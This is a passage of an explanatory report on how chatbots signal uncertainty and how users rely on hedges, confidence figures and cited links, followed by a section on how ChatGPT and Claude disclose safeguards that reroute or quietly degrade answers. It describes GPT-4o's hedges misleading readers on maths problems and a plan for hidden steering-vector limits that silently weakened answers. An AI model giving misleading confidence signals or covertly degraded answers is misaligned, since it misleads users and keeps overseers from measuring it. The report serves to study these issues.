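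Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases matched the models' real confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, for example where "not sure" accompanied an answer in which the model's confidence was low. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but it is a calculation from existing data, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that hedged only when its confidence was low.

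A phrase had a strong effect here and a weak one in Warren and colleagues' study, but the two tasks were very different. Steyvers's participants saw all three levels of confidence over 40 questions, and their only task was to estimate whether the answers were right. Warren's participants saw one level once, so they had nothing to compare it with. Regular chatbot users are somewhere in between, since they see many answers but aren't grading them.

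### Words, numbers and symbols

People generally know that "very likely" means more than "likely", but they disagree widely about what probability it stands for. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how members of the public understand such phrases. It found an average of 84% for "very likely", with individual answers from 20% to 100%.

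Experts don't agree on what such phrases mean either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland, who write the warnings, how many slopes out of 100 would have an avalanche if triggering one was "very likely". Their answers ranged from 28 to 90.

Some organisations have tried to solve the problem by setting official scales. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares such scales, including those of the UN's climate panel (IPCC) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

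| Who | Meaning of "very likely" |
|---|---|
| IPCC scale | 90–100% |
| EFSA scale | 90–95% |
| Members of the public, average (Andreadis and colleagues) | 84% |
| Members of the public, range (Andreadis and colleagues) | 20–100% |
| Avalanche forecasters, range | 28–90 of 100 slopes |

People who haven't seen the official definition of a probability word can interpret it very differently. In European guidance on medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect is one that affects at most 0.1% of patients, but members of the public put "rare" at about 10% on average. Showing people the definitions helps only slightly, according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

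The vaguest phrases may be ones that sound official. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports on Kucharski's online quiz, in which more than 5,000 people assigned probabilities to 19 phrases. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British intelligence reports use for a chance of 40% to 50%. When asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more probable, they split almost evenly. The participants chose to take the quiz, so they aren't a representative sample, but any special interest in probability is unlikely to have made them disagree more than other people would.

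A chatbot may also cause confusion by using a phrase differently from its readers. Models do quite well when simply asked what the words mean. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions. The models' answers were close to human averages, though usually somewhat higher. The biggest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

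But a model can define "very likely" sensibly and still attach the phrase to wrong answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, converted the hedges in models' answers into numbers, using the average value people give each hedge. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, these numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where its hedges did worse than chance and would have misled a reader who relied on them.

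Numbers remove the disagreement about size, and in 10 of the 12 groups for which Andreadis and colleagues found data on preferences, most people wanted them, alone or with words. But "85%" on its own can still have any of the four meanings that came up in Warren's interviews. A sentence such as "About 85 in 100 answers like this one are right" would rule out three of them. Warren and colleagues recommend that chatbots explain what their confidence figures mean, but they didn't test such a sentence.

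Very exact figures are also of little use. More than half of the estimates in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in 5. A reader who thinks in steps of five or ten points will probably gain little from the difference between 83% and 85%, and few models are accurate enough to justify that precision.

*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), an experiment with charts, found that text was a more intuitive sign of uncertainty than blurred or transparent symbols. Text was not clearly more intuitive than colour, but colour was the sign that people associated most with danger. If a chatbot that also displays safety notices shows the bridge's opening date in red, the user may mistake the colour for a safety warning. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026), which tested pointers for augmented-reality displays, found that percentages were clear and easy to compare, although some people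 found them distracting. Neither experiment involved a chatbot.

One of Warren's interviewees suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions with the help of AI-written texts. Some versions highlighted doubtful sentences, and the most elaborate one also explained what was wrong with them. People tended to rank the more elaborate versions as more useful, but the explanations did not measurably improve their scores. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to choose an indicator simply because users say they like it.

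### Why a confident error is judged more harshly

Warren's interviewees found it confusing but acceptable if a chatbot was unsure about an answer that turned out to be right. They were much less forgiving of one that was confident and wrong. A 17-year-old said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

The Brier score gives the same penalty, 0.81, to a wrong answer marked 90% and a right answer marked 10%. But the two mistakes don't usually harm the user equally. Somebody who believes a wrong answer may act on it, while somebody who doubts a right one often loses only the time spent checking. A user who relies on an answer despite a low figure has also been warned, so they have less reason to feel deceived. Warren and colleagues add that a confident error breaks an expectation that the indicator created.

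This is all plausible, but the experimental evidence is thin. In Warren's experiment, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when people learned the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when they learned it was right. A confident error therefore leaves people with less trust than a hesitant right answer does, but so does any error. To learn whether confidence makes an error worse, you have to compare confident errors with hesitant ones.

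In the paper's closest test, the effect of the confidence level on the change in trust depended on whether the answer was right (p = .025), but this accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation. With more than 4,000 people in the analysis, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The test also measures how far trust fell, not where it ended up. High confidence had given people a better first impression, so their trust had further to fall, and they may have ended up trusting the chatbot about as much as people who had seen it give a wrong answer hesitantly.

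An older experiment found a larger effect. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI was right, with its stated confidence as their main clue. After ten questions with sensible confidence figures, one group saw five confident errors and another saw five right answers with low confidence, before the sensible figures resumed. The group that saw confident errors went on to bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 in a group that saw only sensible figures, and their bets hadn't recovered by the end of the 60 questions. Right answers with low confidence reduced the bets much less.

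However, earnings differed little between the two groups that saw misleading figures. Afterwards, people who had seen confident errors earned about 4.0 cents per question and those who had seen hesitant right answers earned about 4.2, compared with 5.2 for people who saw sensible figures throughout. A single confident error had no statistically clear effect on bets. The experiment also lacked a group that saw five extra errors with low confidence, so it can't separate the effect of confidence from that of the errors. Because people could bet that the AI was wrong, a low bet shows that they doubted their own verdict on the answer, which isn't quite the same as distrusting the AI.

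Warren and colleagues conclude that it may be better for chatbots to understate their confidence than to overstate it. This is sensible where a mistake could do serious harm. As a general rule, though, understating confidence would lead users to doubt many more right answers, and an effect of 0.1% is a weak reason to accept that.

People can only hold a confident error against a chatbot if they find out about it. In both experiments, the researchers revealed the right answers, which rarely happens in ordinary use. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) asked people whether an AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Only 26% of those with an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with an underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident. Neither group's trust in the AI differed significantly from that of people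 whose AI was well calibrated.

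## Do confidence displays and cited sources help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

People may notice and understand a confidence figure but still not make better decisions with it. Researchers tested this on simpler AI systems before chatbots became common. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in a 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use an AI's instead. Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. These figures were well calibrated, and participants had a reason to use them because they earned 5 cents for each right prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

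When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the confidence figure chose the AI's prediction clearly more often than people who didn't. At lower confidence the figure made little difference, although people seemed to follow the AI slightly less when its confidence was below 60%.

Participants' final predictions were no more accurate when they saw the AI's confidence scores than when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because people and the AI found the same cases hard. When the AI was unsure, participants had good reason to doubt it but no better prediction of their own. They were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the AI, which was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. When the AI was sure, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so seeing its confidence could improve few decisions.

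If a question has only two possible answers and a person and an AI disagree, one of them must be right. Always keeping her own answer therefore helps the person only if she is more accurate than the AI in such cases. For example, a person who would be right 52% of the time should still follow an AI that is 55% confident, even though that is close to guessing.

The experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a small improvement. But it does show why the value of a confidence figure depends on what else people can use, since these participants had only their own judgment.

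### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Chatbot users can usually check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

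One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
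| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Nearly all the accuracy gain came from questions that the AI got wrong, where overreliance fell from 67% to 52%. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects.

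People without the AI did about as well as the best group that had it, and they were faster than the group that saw AI answers without hedges. They said they had used their own web search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in that group. This shows that a fluent answer can keep people from doing a search that would have served them better. The study is little help in judging the value of current chatbots, because its assistant was wrong half the time.

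Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. Hedges could help only by making people more careful. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The experiment therefore tests a prompt to be cautious more than a confidence estimate. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers would probably have helped more.

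The random hedging also makes it possible to estimate when a hedge is worth adding. In the impersonal group, hedging a right answer reduced the share of people who answered correctly from 94.8% to 83.1%, a loss of 11.7 points. Hedging a wrong answer raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 points. The two balance when the answer has a 57% chance of being right:

15.2 / (11.7 + 15.2) = 0.57

The break-even point for first-person hedges is about 69%. These estimates are rough because they come from only eight questions, and a hedge may be worthwhile at a higher probability if a mistake could harm someone. But they suggest that an accurate chatbot shouldn't hedge every answer. If 90% of its answers were right and people reacted as they did here, an impersonal hedge on every answer would reduce users' accuracy from about 89% to 80%.

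### Why might first-person doubt work better?

First-person and impersonal wording may affect people differently because they suggest different reasons for the uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). Looking elsewhere makes sense if "I'm not sure" suggests that this AI doesn't know, but may seem pointless if "It's not clear" suggests that nobody knows. The researchers also cite earlier findings that first-person messages engage people more.

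First-person hedges may also have made people doubt the AI in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 43.6% of responses in the first-person group were correct, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again, averaging 2.91 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.36 in the impersonal group and 3.25 in the no-hedge group.

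For the individual answer, though, the impersonal hedge had the clearer effect. It lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not significant. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in overall agreement or accuracy. So the evidence that first-person hedges work better is suggestive at most, and it is too early to tell developers to always use "I".

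The strength of the hedge probably matters more than the pronoun. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with the more neutral "I would answer it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's".

The 4% is hard to compare with the 73% agreement with hedged first-person answers in the medical experiment. The medical hedges came before a detailed answer with links, and the 73% includes people who looked the answer up and found that the AI was right.

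### Marking the whole answer, each step or each word

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps, using a design similar to that of the hedging experiment. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. Four answers were right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or use a search panel beside them. A quarter of them saw no confidence information, and the others saw one of these displays:

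- a bar that showed the model's self-stated uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage based on the model's self-stated uncertainty
- the answer's text with doubtful words in red, based on the probabilities of the words.

| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
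| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct overall | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but about equally for right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marking reassured people. Someone who sees a few words marked in red may assume that the rest of the text is reliable, but a false statement can consist entirely of words to which the model assigned a high probability.

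Some participants found the red words a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise". The evidence from other experiments is also mixed. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which word-level cues reduced overreliance, though people often took longer. Highlighting words therefore doesn't always make people more trusting.

The step-by-step diagram, by contrast, reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links for 31.8% of the answers, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers, but agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw no display. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram as a substitute for checking.

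People with the diagram used web searches to check 15.7% of the right answers and 33.9% of the wrong ones. People without a display checked 34.2% of answers overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong ones. The diagram therefore seems to have mainly reduced searches about right answers, as a good indicator should. However, people with the diagram still accepted just as many wrong answers as people without a display.

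One reason is that the questions were hard to check. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half of the questions right. The confidence figures may not have helped much either, because the researchers deliberately left them as the model produced them, and current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers. Some participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers.

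It is also unclear whether the level of detail caused the differences between the groups, because the displays differed in visual form and in how they estimated confidence. The bar and the diagram used figures the model stated itself, while the red words used word probabilities. The diagram also organised the answer into arguments for and against, so it was an explanation as well as a confidence display. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information", a reason unrelated to the percentages.

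Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method and display. That is reasonable for comparing three possible products, but to isolate the effect of detail, researchers would have to hold the method and display constant. For example, they could have a model output a confidence score for each sentence, then show some people every score and others only the average, in the same format.

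### Do links to sources help?

Unlike a confidence percentage, a link can give users a place to find the right answer, but it can also make an answer look reliable to people who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Its answers came with no links, one link or five links. Some people got links from a web search for the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions.

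People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with links more, even when the links were random, although relevant links raised trust further. Five links raised trust no more than one did. Participants used the mouse to check links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, so most of the extra trust came from the mere presence of a link.

When people did check the links, they gave lower trust ratings. Finding an irrelevant link probably does reduce trust, but the experiment can't show that checking caused the lower ratings, because the researchers didn't decide at random who would check. People may have checked the answers they already doubted, and in the theory behind the experiment, checking is a sign of low trust. The experiment also measured only trust ratings, so it can't show whether links led people to accept more false answers.

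Kim and some of the same colleagues tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

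The first two columns of figures in this table come from the experiment. The other two are calculated from them, assuming people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Users correct if the chatbot is right 50% of the time | Users correct if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
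| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When answers came with no explanation or links, people accepted more wrong ones than right ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

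Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Links alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links led people to accept even more right answers, but it undid much of the benefit for wrong ones. On these figures, links alone are best only if fewer than about 57% of the chatbot's answers are right, and above that it is better to show both links and an explanation.

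These links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots don't always give such good links. Kim and colleagues suspect that bad links wouldn't help and might do harm by making answers look more trustworthy. The finding that people trusted answers more when they came with random links supports this worry.

Even good links don't help much if people ignore them. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and participants opened links for only 26% of the answers that included them. In a preliminary study, where 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, the rate was 64%. They may have checked more because somebody was watching, so rates from such sessions are a poor guide to ordinary use.

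When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because careful people open more links. But even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They may have opened the wrong page, skimmed the source or failed to notice that it contradicted the chatbot.

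### Errors that are visible in the answer

Users can sometimes find a mistake without a source because the explanation contradicts itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in the same experiment did this. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

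So contradictions made people more suspicious, but most still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. This comparison is less reliable than the one for links because the contradictions arose naturally in three questions, and some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. Users could then see for themselves what is wrong, which a general confidence figure doesn't show them. But this method would miss wrong answers with consistent explanations, and nine of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were consistent.

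### When people trust the AI less but change little

PaperTrail, a system built by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, automates much of the comparison between a chatbot's answer and its sources. It divides the answer into separate claims and matches them to evidence in a set of research papers. It also marks unsupported claims and points out relevant claims missing from the answer.

Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA tested PaperTrail by each editing two AI-written drafts of about 300 words about papers on Mars exploration. For one draft, they could question a chatbot through PaperTrail. For the other, they used the same chatbot, but it only linked its answers to passages in the papers. People trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail (3.68 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.22 after using the other version), but they didn't edit its draft more.

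Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance as the similarity between the draft and the edited text, ignoring common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, which is not a significant difference. Somebody who changes 40 words in a text of 160, for example, gets a score of 0.75.

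One possible explanation is that learning a new interface distracted participants from editing, since they had only about 20 minutes per task. They did find PaperTrail less usable, but they rated their workload almost the same with both systems, which counts against this explanation. The researchers also suggest that people may have trusted the open, detailed interface even as they trusted the AI less. Or the system may have reassured some users and alarmed others, and the effects cancelled out.

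The work needed to act on a doubt may also matter. In the medical experiments, a sceptical participant could change a "yes" to a "no" with one click, whereas an editor who doubts a text has to work out what it should say instead and then write it.

The result doesn't show that the scientists overlooked errors. Someone who corrects the only false number in a draft gets almost the same reliance score as someone who changes nothing, and leaving an accurate sentence alone isn't overreliance. With 26 people whose scores varied widely, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in editing. To find out whether PaperTrail improves the final text, researchers would have to count the errors left in it.

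### Do the effects last?

Each of these chat experiments observed people in a single session. Over weeks, users might stop noticing an indicator, or they might learn when to take it seriously.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied repeated use of a tool that was not a chatbot. It recommended working hours to 51 ride and delivery drivers and estimated their earnings. The drivers could use it on seven days over two weeks. It had four versions. The basic one gave an average estimate for the week and for each hour. The second gave daily totals instead of a weekly one. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate. The fourth kept these ranges but replaced "you will earn" with a more cautious statement about what a driver following the schedule would earn on average.

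Before trying the recommendations, drivers who saw ranges with the ordinary wording trusted the tool 0.84 points more on a 5-point scale than those who saw the basic version. Drivers who saw ranges with the cautious wording trusted it about as much as those who saw the basic version. By the end, trust no longer differed significantly between any of the versions, so a survey on the first day would have given a misleading impression of how much ranges help.

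During the trial, drivers who saw the cautious wording trusted the tool 0.75 points less than those who saw the same ranges without it. But they didn't rely on it less, and their reliance was 0.27 higher than with the basic version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Daily totals raised reliance by the same amount. Chen and colleagues suggest that these versions gave drivers more realistic expectations, which made them less likely to give up on the tool.

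This is plausible, but the researchers measured reliance in an unusual way. They counted a driver as not relying on the tool if she said she would use it less the next day or if she didn't complete the next day's survey, so a driver who was tired of surveys counted the same as one who rejected the advice. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and each version started with only about a dozen users. If disappointed drivers dropped out, the average trust of those who remained would also overstate the trust of the whole group.

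The drivers could compare the tool's estimates with their actual earnings every day. Those who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated trusted it more, but this difference in trust shrank by about 0.12 points a day. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said their first day or two had influenced whether they followed the recommendations for the rest of the trial.

Many chatbot users get no such feedback. Unlike a driver, who knows by the evening what she has earned, someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may never find out whether the answer was right. Even after long use, they would have trouble learning how reliable its confidence figures are.

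## What do chat products show when a safeguard steps in?

A user can't look up whether a safeguard changed a chatbot's answer, the way she could look up a fact about a medicine, so she depends on what the company decides to show her. Companies have used four designs.

| Design | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent change | Nothing | Claude Fable 5's first limit on help with building advanced AI models, June 2026 |
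| Disclosure on request | The name of the model, if she asks | ChatGPT's switching of models for sensitive messages, from September 2025 |
| Visible notice | A message when the safeguard acts | Claude's fallback to a less capable model, 2026 |
| Standing label | A warning beside a feature, whether or not anything has happened | OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels, from February 2026 |

Suppose a novelist chooses a model for its prose, and her hero's despair triggers a safeguard that switches the chapter to another model. If the switch is silent, she notices at most that the writing has become flatter. If the product discloses the switch only on request, she will find out only if she suspects something and asks. With a visible notice, she knows about the switch without having to guess. From a standing label, she would know that switches can happen, but not that one just had.

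### ChatGPT in September 2025

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. ChatGPT would do this when the system detected signs of acute distress, for example, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and been harder to manipulate.

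OpenAI had announced the policy, but ChatGPT didn't clearly tell users each time it switched models. By the end of the month, many subscribers were furious. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they objected to paying for a choice of models that ChatGPT overrode when a topic became emotionally or legally sensitive. They couldn't turn this off or easily tell when it happened. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". The Decoder reported that questions about the model's own persona or awareness also triggered a switch, and that some critics found the system patronising.

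Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, answered in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. Turley wrote that OpenAI was testing the system and that it switched models for single messages, not for the rest of the conversation. He added, "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked."

That helps a little, but a user has to suspect a switch before she asks. The reply is also hard to interpret because the model can change from one message to the next. If one model wrote the sensitive answer and another handles the harmless question "Which model are you?", the user needs to know which one the reply refers to, and Turley's statement doesn't cover this.

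Some users apparently did see a label. In an undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user described getting answers marked "GPT-5 used" after choosing the older GPT-4o. Without an explanation, the label was of limited use, because the user couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had replaced the model or mislabelled the answer.

The complaint that the substitutes were inferior is weaker, at least for people in a crisis. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians reviewed answers from deliberately difficult conversations and found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o about severe mental health problems and 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the GPT-5 it tested was an October version, not one of the models that answered in September. The results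 also don't apply to the novelist, who isn't in a crisis and has lost the style she chose.

OpenAI may reroute messages from many people like her. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages (both figures are invented). Of a million messages, 500 would contain such signs. The detector would flag 450 of those and about 1,000 others, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be false. In explaining its estimates, OpenAI acknowledges that a system has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of rare cases.

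The same arithmetic may explain why a visible notice is awkward here. Most people who saw "We changed models because you seem distressed" would not be distressed, and the message might hurt some of those who were. Turley didn't give this as a reason, and it isn't a good argument against a neutral notice that only names the model.

OpenAI has since changed the models involved more than what it tells users about the switches. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, sensitive messages went to GPT-5 Instant from 3 October 2025, because by then it handled them as well as the slower reasoning model did. Users could still learn the model's name by asking. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which ended the dispute over that model. The release notes up to the end of May 2026 don't mention a new notice for these switches. That month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize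 context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for recognising risk that emerges gradually, which suggests that detection no longer depends only on single alarming messages.

Some users still suspect silent switching. In August 2026, users in the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* complained that a small model, GPT-5.5 mini, was writing answers labelled "5.6 Sol used". OpenAI replied that it may temporarily limit access to some models because of "account activity" and that it couldn't give details of these checks. OpenAI didn't address the label, and it isn't clear that the limits were related to the content of the chats. If the users were right, the label was worse than no label, because it misled the people who checked it. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access*, an undated help page, says only that users "may" receive a notification when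 their access is limited.

OpenAI chose to show notices in its coding assistant, Codex, but some users did not get them at first. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026, automated monitors rerouted requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that an early test version of the command-line program already showed a notice when this happened and that the other versions would do so within days. Until then, programmers using those other versions could be switched to GPT-5.2 without being told.

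### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict safeguards. If a request seemed to concern hacking or risky biology, Claude visibly switched to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Fable 5 still answered requests for help with building the most advanced language models, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers worse.

Users could learn this only from the system card, the long document in which Anthropic describes a model's tests and safeguards. The original version, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, states that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". It says Anthropic could alter the instructions the model received, push its internal calculations in a chosen direction while it worked (a "steering vector"), or apply a small piece of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic,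 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (figures also reproduced in thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), but nobody outside the company could tell which requests were affected.

Anthropic's reason for the limit is separate from its reason for hiding it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies the limit by the risk that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

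*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement explaining why the safeguard was hidden. The statement says that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

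This argument has some force, because Fable 5's visible safeguards were very broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered one the day after the release. But the journalist could see the mistake and publish it, and the question soon got a normal answer. Nobody could have reported a similar mistake by the hidden safeguard, because a user would just have received a poor answer and blamed the model or herself. Anthropic may well have been right to expect few false alarms, but its users had no way to check.

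Only some of the critics' objections were about secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the most basic objection, that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who develops openly available models, went further in a comment quoted by Understanding AI, calling a model "categorically misaligned" if it automatically becomes less intelligent and doesn't tell him. If Anthropic was willing to weaken answers secretly on one topic, people could reasonably wonder whether it would do the same on others.

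Researchers also worried that they could no longer measure the model properly. Anthropic reported that on Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of runs. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the relevant safeguards lifted, scored 88.0%. Anthropic could report the fallbacks next to the score because they were visible. But an outside researcher who tested Fable 5 on building language models would have recorded a lower score without knowing that a safeguard had caused it.

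Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding back everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limit would also hamper people developing AI for diseases such as cancer. His fear may have been exaggerated, since the revised system card describes a narrow target, such as the infrastructure for training large models. But because the limit was hidden, those researchers could not tell whether it affected their work.

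Anthropic gave in late on 10 June, about a day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false alarms while Anthropic refined the safeguards. The system card of 11 June describes the new design, in which such requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. The API, which developers use to run Claude in their own programs, now returns a reason for a blocked request.

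A notice can't satisfy someone who thinks the restriction is wrong. Howard proposed, as quoted in Fortune (2026), that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier work and let everyone else have it. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions. Anthropic kept the restriction, which still applies to newer models.

### What Claude's users see now

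The current rules are in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an undated help page that covers models up to Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Automated checks run on every request and on everything else the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories about the user. If a student uploads a virology paper and asks for a summary, the paper's text may therefore set off a safeguard.

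If this happens, Claude runs her request again on an Opus model in the same conversation. She sees a notice that the model has switched, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The menu then stays on Opus. If she moves on to her essay on Roman history and forgets to change it back, she will keep getting the less capable model, even though the essay didn't trigger the safeguard. Switching back doesn't always work, because the paper is still part of the conversation and can trigger the same check again.

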